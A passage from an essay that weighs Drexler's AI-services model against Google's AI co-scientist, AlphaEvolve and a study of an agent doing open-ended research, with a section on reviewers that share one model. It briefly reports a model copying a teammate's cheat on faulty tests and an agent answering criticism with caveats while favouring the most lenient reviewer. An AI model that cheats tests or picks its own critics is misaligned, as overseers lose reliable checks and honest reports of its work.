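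The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, and the ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time. For the leading ones it simulates a scientific debate over several turns before choosing a winner, while weaker ones get a single-turn comparison. In the standard Elo system, a hypothesis rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability

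1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A newcomer at 1,200 would therefore have about a 9% chance against a hypothesis rated 1,600. It would gain ten times as many points from a win as it would lose from a defeat.

Across 203 research goals, the judge tended to rate the system's later hypotheses higher than its earlier ones, but Gottweis and colleagues point out that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth".

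They also asked experts to rank the system's output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 goals. The system had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 was best and 4 was worst. Its lead was small, because the four systems' ranks must average 2.5.

Laboratory tests provided stronger evidence:

| What the system proposed | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 drugs | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
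| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against leukaemia | 3 drugs | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of leukaemia drugs | 7 combinations | 5 worked better together in one cell line, 3 in another |
| New targets for treating liver scarring | Drugs for 3 targets | 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

KIRA6, the one successful drug in the second row, was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison. But it was less potent against two other leukaemia lines than against the comparison cells, so a dose high enough to work on those lines would also harm the comparison cells.

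The researchers also asked the system how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. In two days, it produced a leading hypothesis that matched a finding a research group had made but not yet published.

These successes don't show that the ranking works. For the first row, oncologists read the 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five to test. Nobody tested low-ranked suggestions for comparison, so the successes could be due to the ranking, the oncologists' choices or the general quality of the suggestions. The system did save the experts time. Writing the request for the drug combinations took less than an hour, and choosing which ones to test took about three hours.

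### What a model judge gives up

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes AlphaEvolve's stability to judging programs by the results of running them instead of by the subjective opinions of people or models. The search can therefore continue for a long time without building on a model's mistaken opinions. For example, a program that packs circles badly gets a low score even if a model would have rated it highly. A faulty evaluator can still misdirect the search.

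A tournament has no such anchor. Its ratings are relative, so even a set of worthless hypotheses will have a winner. The judge may also be biased toward whichever hypothesis comes first. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system that compares each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, to limit this bias. But swapping the order can't correct a judge's error about biology, because the same error will affect both comparisons.

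Google's own tests of the co-scientist show how much a model judge depends on outside information. The reviewing agent gave ideas already in the literature an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. On a set of difficult science questions, the agent with search rated a correct answer above an incorrect one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests used Gemini 2.0 models, and Gottweis and colleagues expect newer ones to do better.

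People may also read too much into a well-ranked hypothesis. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that they can mistake an idea that is ready to test for a scientific discovery. The co-scientist's drug suggestions are an example, since inhibiting cells in a dish is only an early step towards treating a patient. The service supplies ideas that a laboratory still has to evaluate.

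### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence comes from a study all three helped conduct.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1.

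The agent did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing its own computing environment, but its judgement was much worse. It started with ideas like those the human researchers had tried, but rejected the most ambitious ones within ten hours based on small tests. In one paper, it tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed. It finished both projects with more than half of the model budget unspent.

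The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views about how to answer the questions. Still, both rejections were clear, and the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one project with an OpenAI model and different software. The study is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026. It can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take repeated measurements, and developers have released stronger models since.

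Models may be closing the gap. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store, with one avoidable human intervention. Before the research study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. Judgement might improve as quickly if developers found a way to train it. Kirgis and colleagues note that a model that could reliably recognise good research could be used to train models to produce it. In their study, the agent's own AI reviewer rejected every draft across 15 rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer might simply reject everything.

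The training idea is plausible, but the app is weak evidence for it, because publishing a simple app is mostly a series of steps with visible results. For now, AI services can't do open-ended research well. But this gap doesn't favor the AGI agent, because the system that failed was already a general model free to choose its own steps. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development needs open-ended research. If AI development is mostly a matter of improving measurable scores, search loops could do a large share of the work that Drexler assigned to development services.

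### Who makes the services

AlphaEvolve automates only the design stage of Drexler's development service. People still define the search spaces, as he expected. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes the evaluator as "typically provided by the user", and the team that worked on encrypted calculations also relied on a programmer for the instructions, starting code and evaluator.

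Google DeepMind has begun to automate this preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes an assistant that takes a description of a problem and drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator, so that people who don't normally write code can begin a search. Its instructions include techniques that experienced users discovered. The first drafts were sometimes wrong, often because the description left something out, so users try the setup on a small scale before running a full search.

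Eleven mathematicians with access to this interface created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or over two per person per day. An assistant can help them revise an experiment faster, but it can't account for a requirement that the mathematician hasn't thought of yet.

Writing an evaluator depends on human judgement. No program can check exactly whether a score captures what a client wants, so AlphaEvolve can't search for the right evaluator the way it searches for a sorting function. Drexler pointed out that services for developing services can build one another, which avoids an endless chain of developers. But a chain of evaluators has to end with a person who can say whether the result is what they wanted.

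### Checks that share a model

Drexler expected services to keep one another in check. Section 12.8 of his report is titled "The CAIS model enables competition and adversarial checks", and in section 4 he writes that the model "naturally employs diversity". But the cost of training encourages developers to build many services on a few general models. If they do, a service that looks for faults may have the same blind spots as the service it is checking.

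A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a share *c* of flaws is invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses a share *r* of the rest. With *k* reviewers, the share of flaws that gets through is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ᵏ

If *c* is zero and *r* is 10%, three reviewers let through only one flaw in 1,000. If there are flaws that no reviewer can detect, and they make up 5% of the total, at least one flaw in 20 gets through however many reviewers the client adds.

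The co-scientist has this weakness because all its agents ran on Gemini 2.0. Developers could reduce the risk by combining different models, which Gottweis and colleagues say the system could do. But using models from different companies may not be enough. The repeat of the research project with another company's model still reproduced nearly all the failures. That is only one case, and models do differ in other ways. In Vaid's experiments with faulty tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna often copied a teammate's cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

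Separate roles can help even when the same model fills them, but having a variety of critics is of little use if the proposer can choose which one to believe. In the research study, the agent's internal reviewer used the same model but saw only the finished paper, and it found many of the faults that human experts later described. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

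AlphaEvolve's proposer cannot choose whether the evaluator's score is used, because the loop acts on the score regardless of how the proposer interprets it. An exact evaluator also shares none of a language model's blind spots, whichever company supplies the model. No such evaluator exists for tasks that depend on human judgement, so people or other models have to provide the checks that Drexler relied on.
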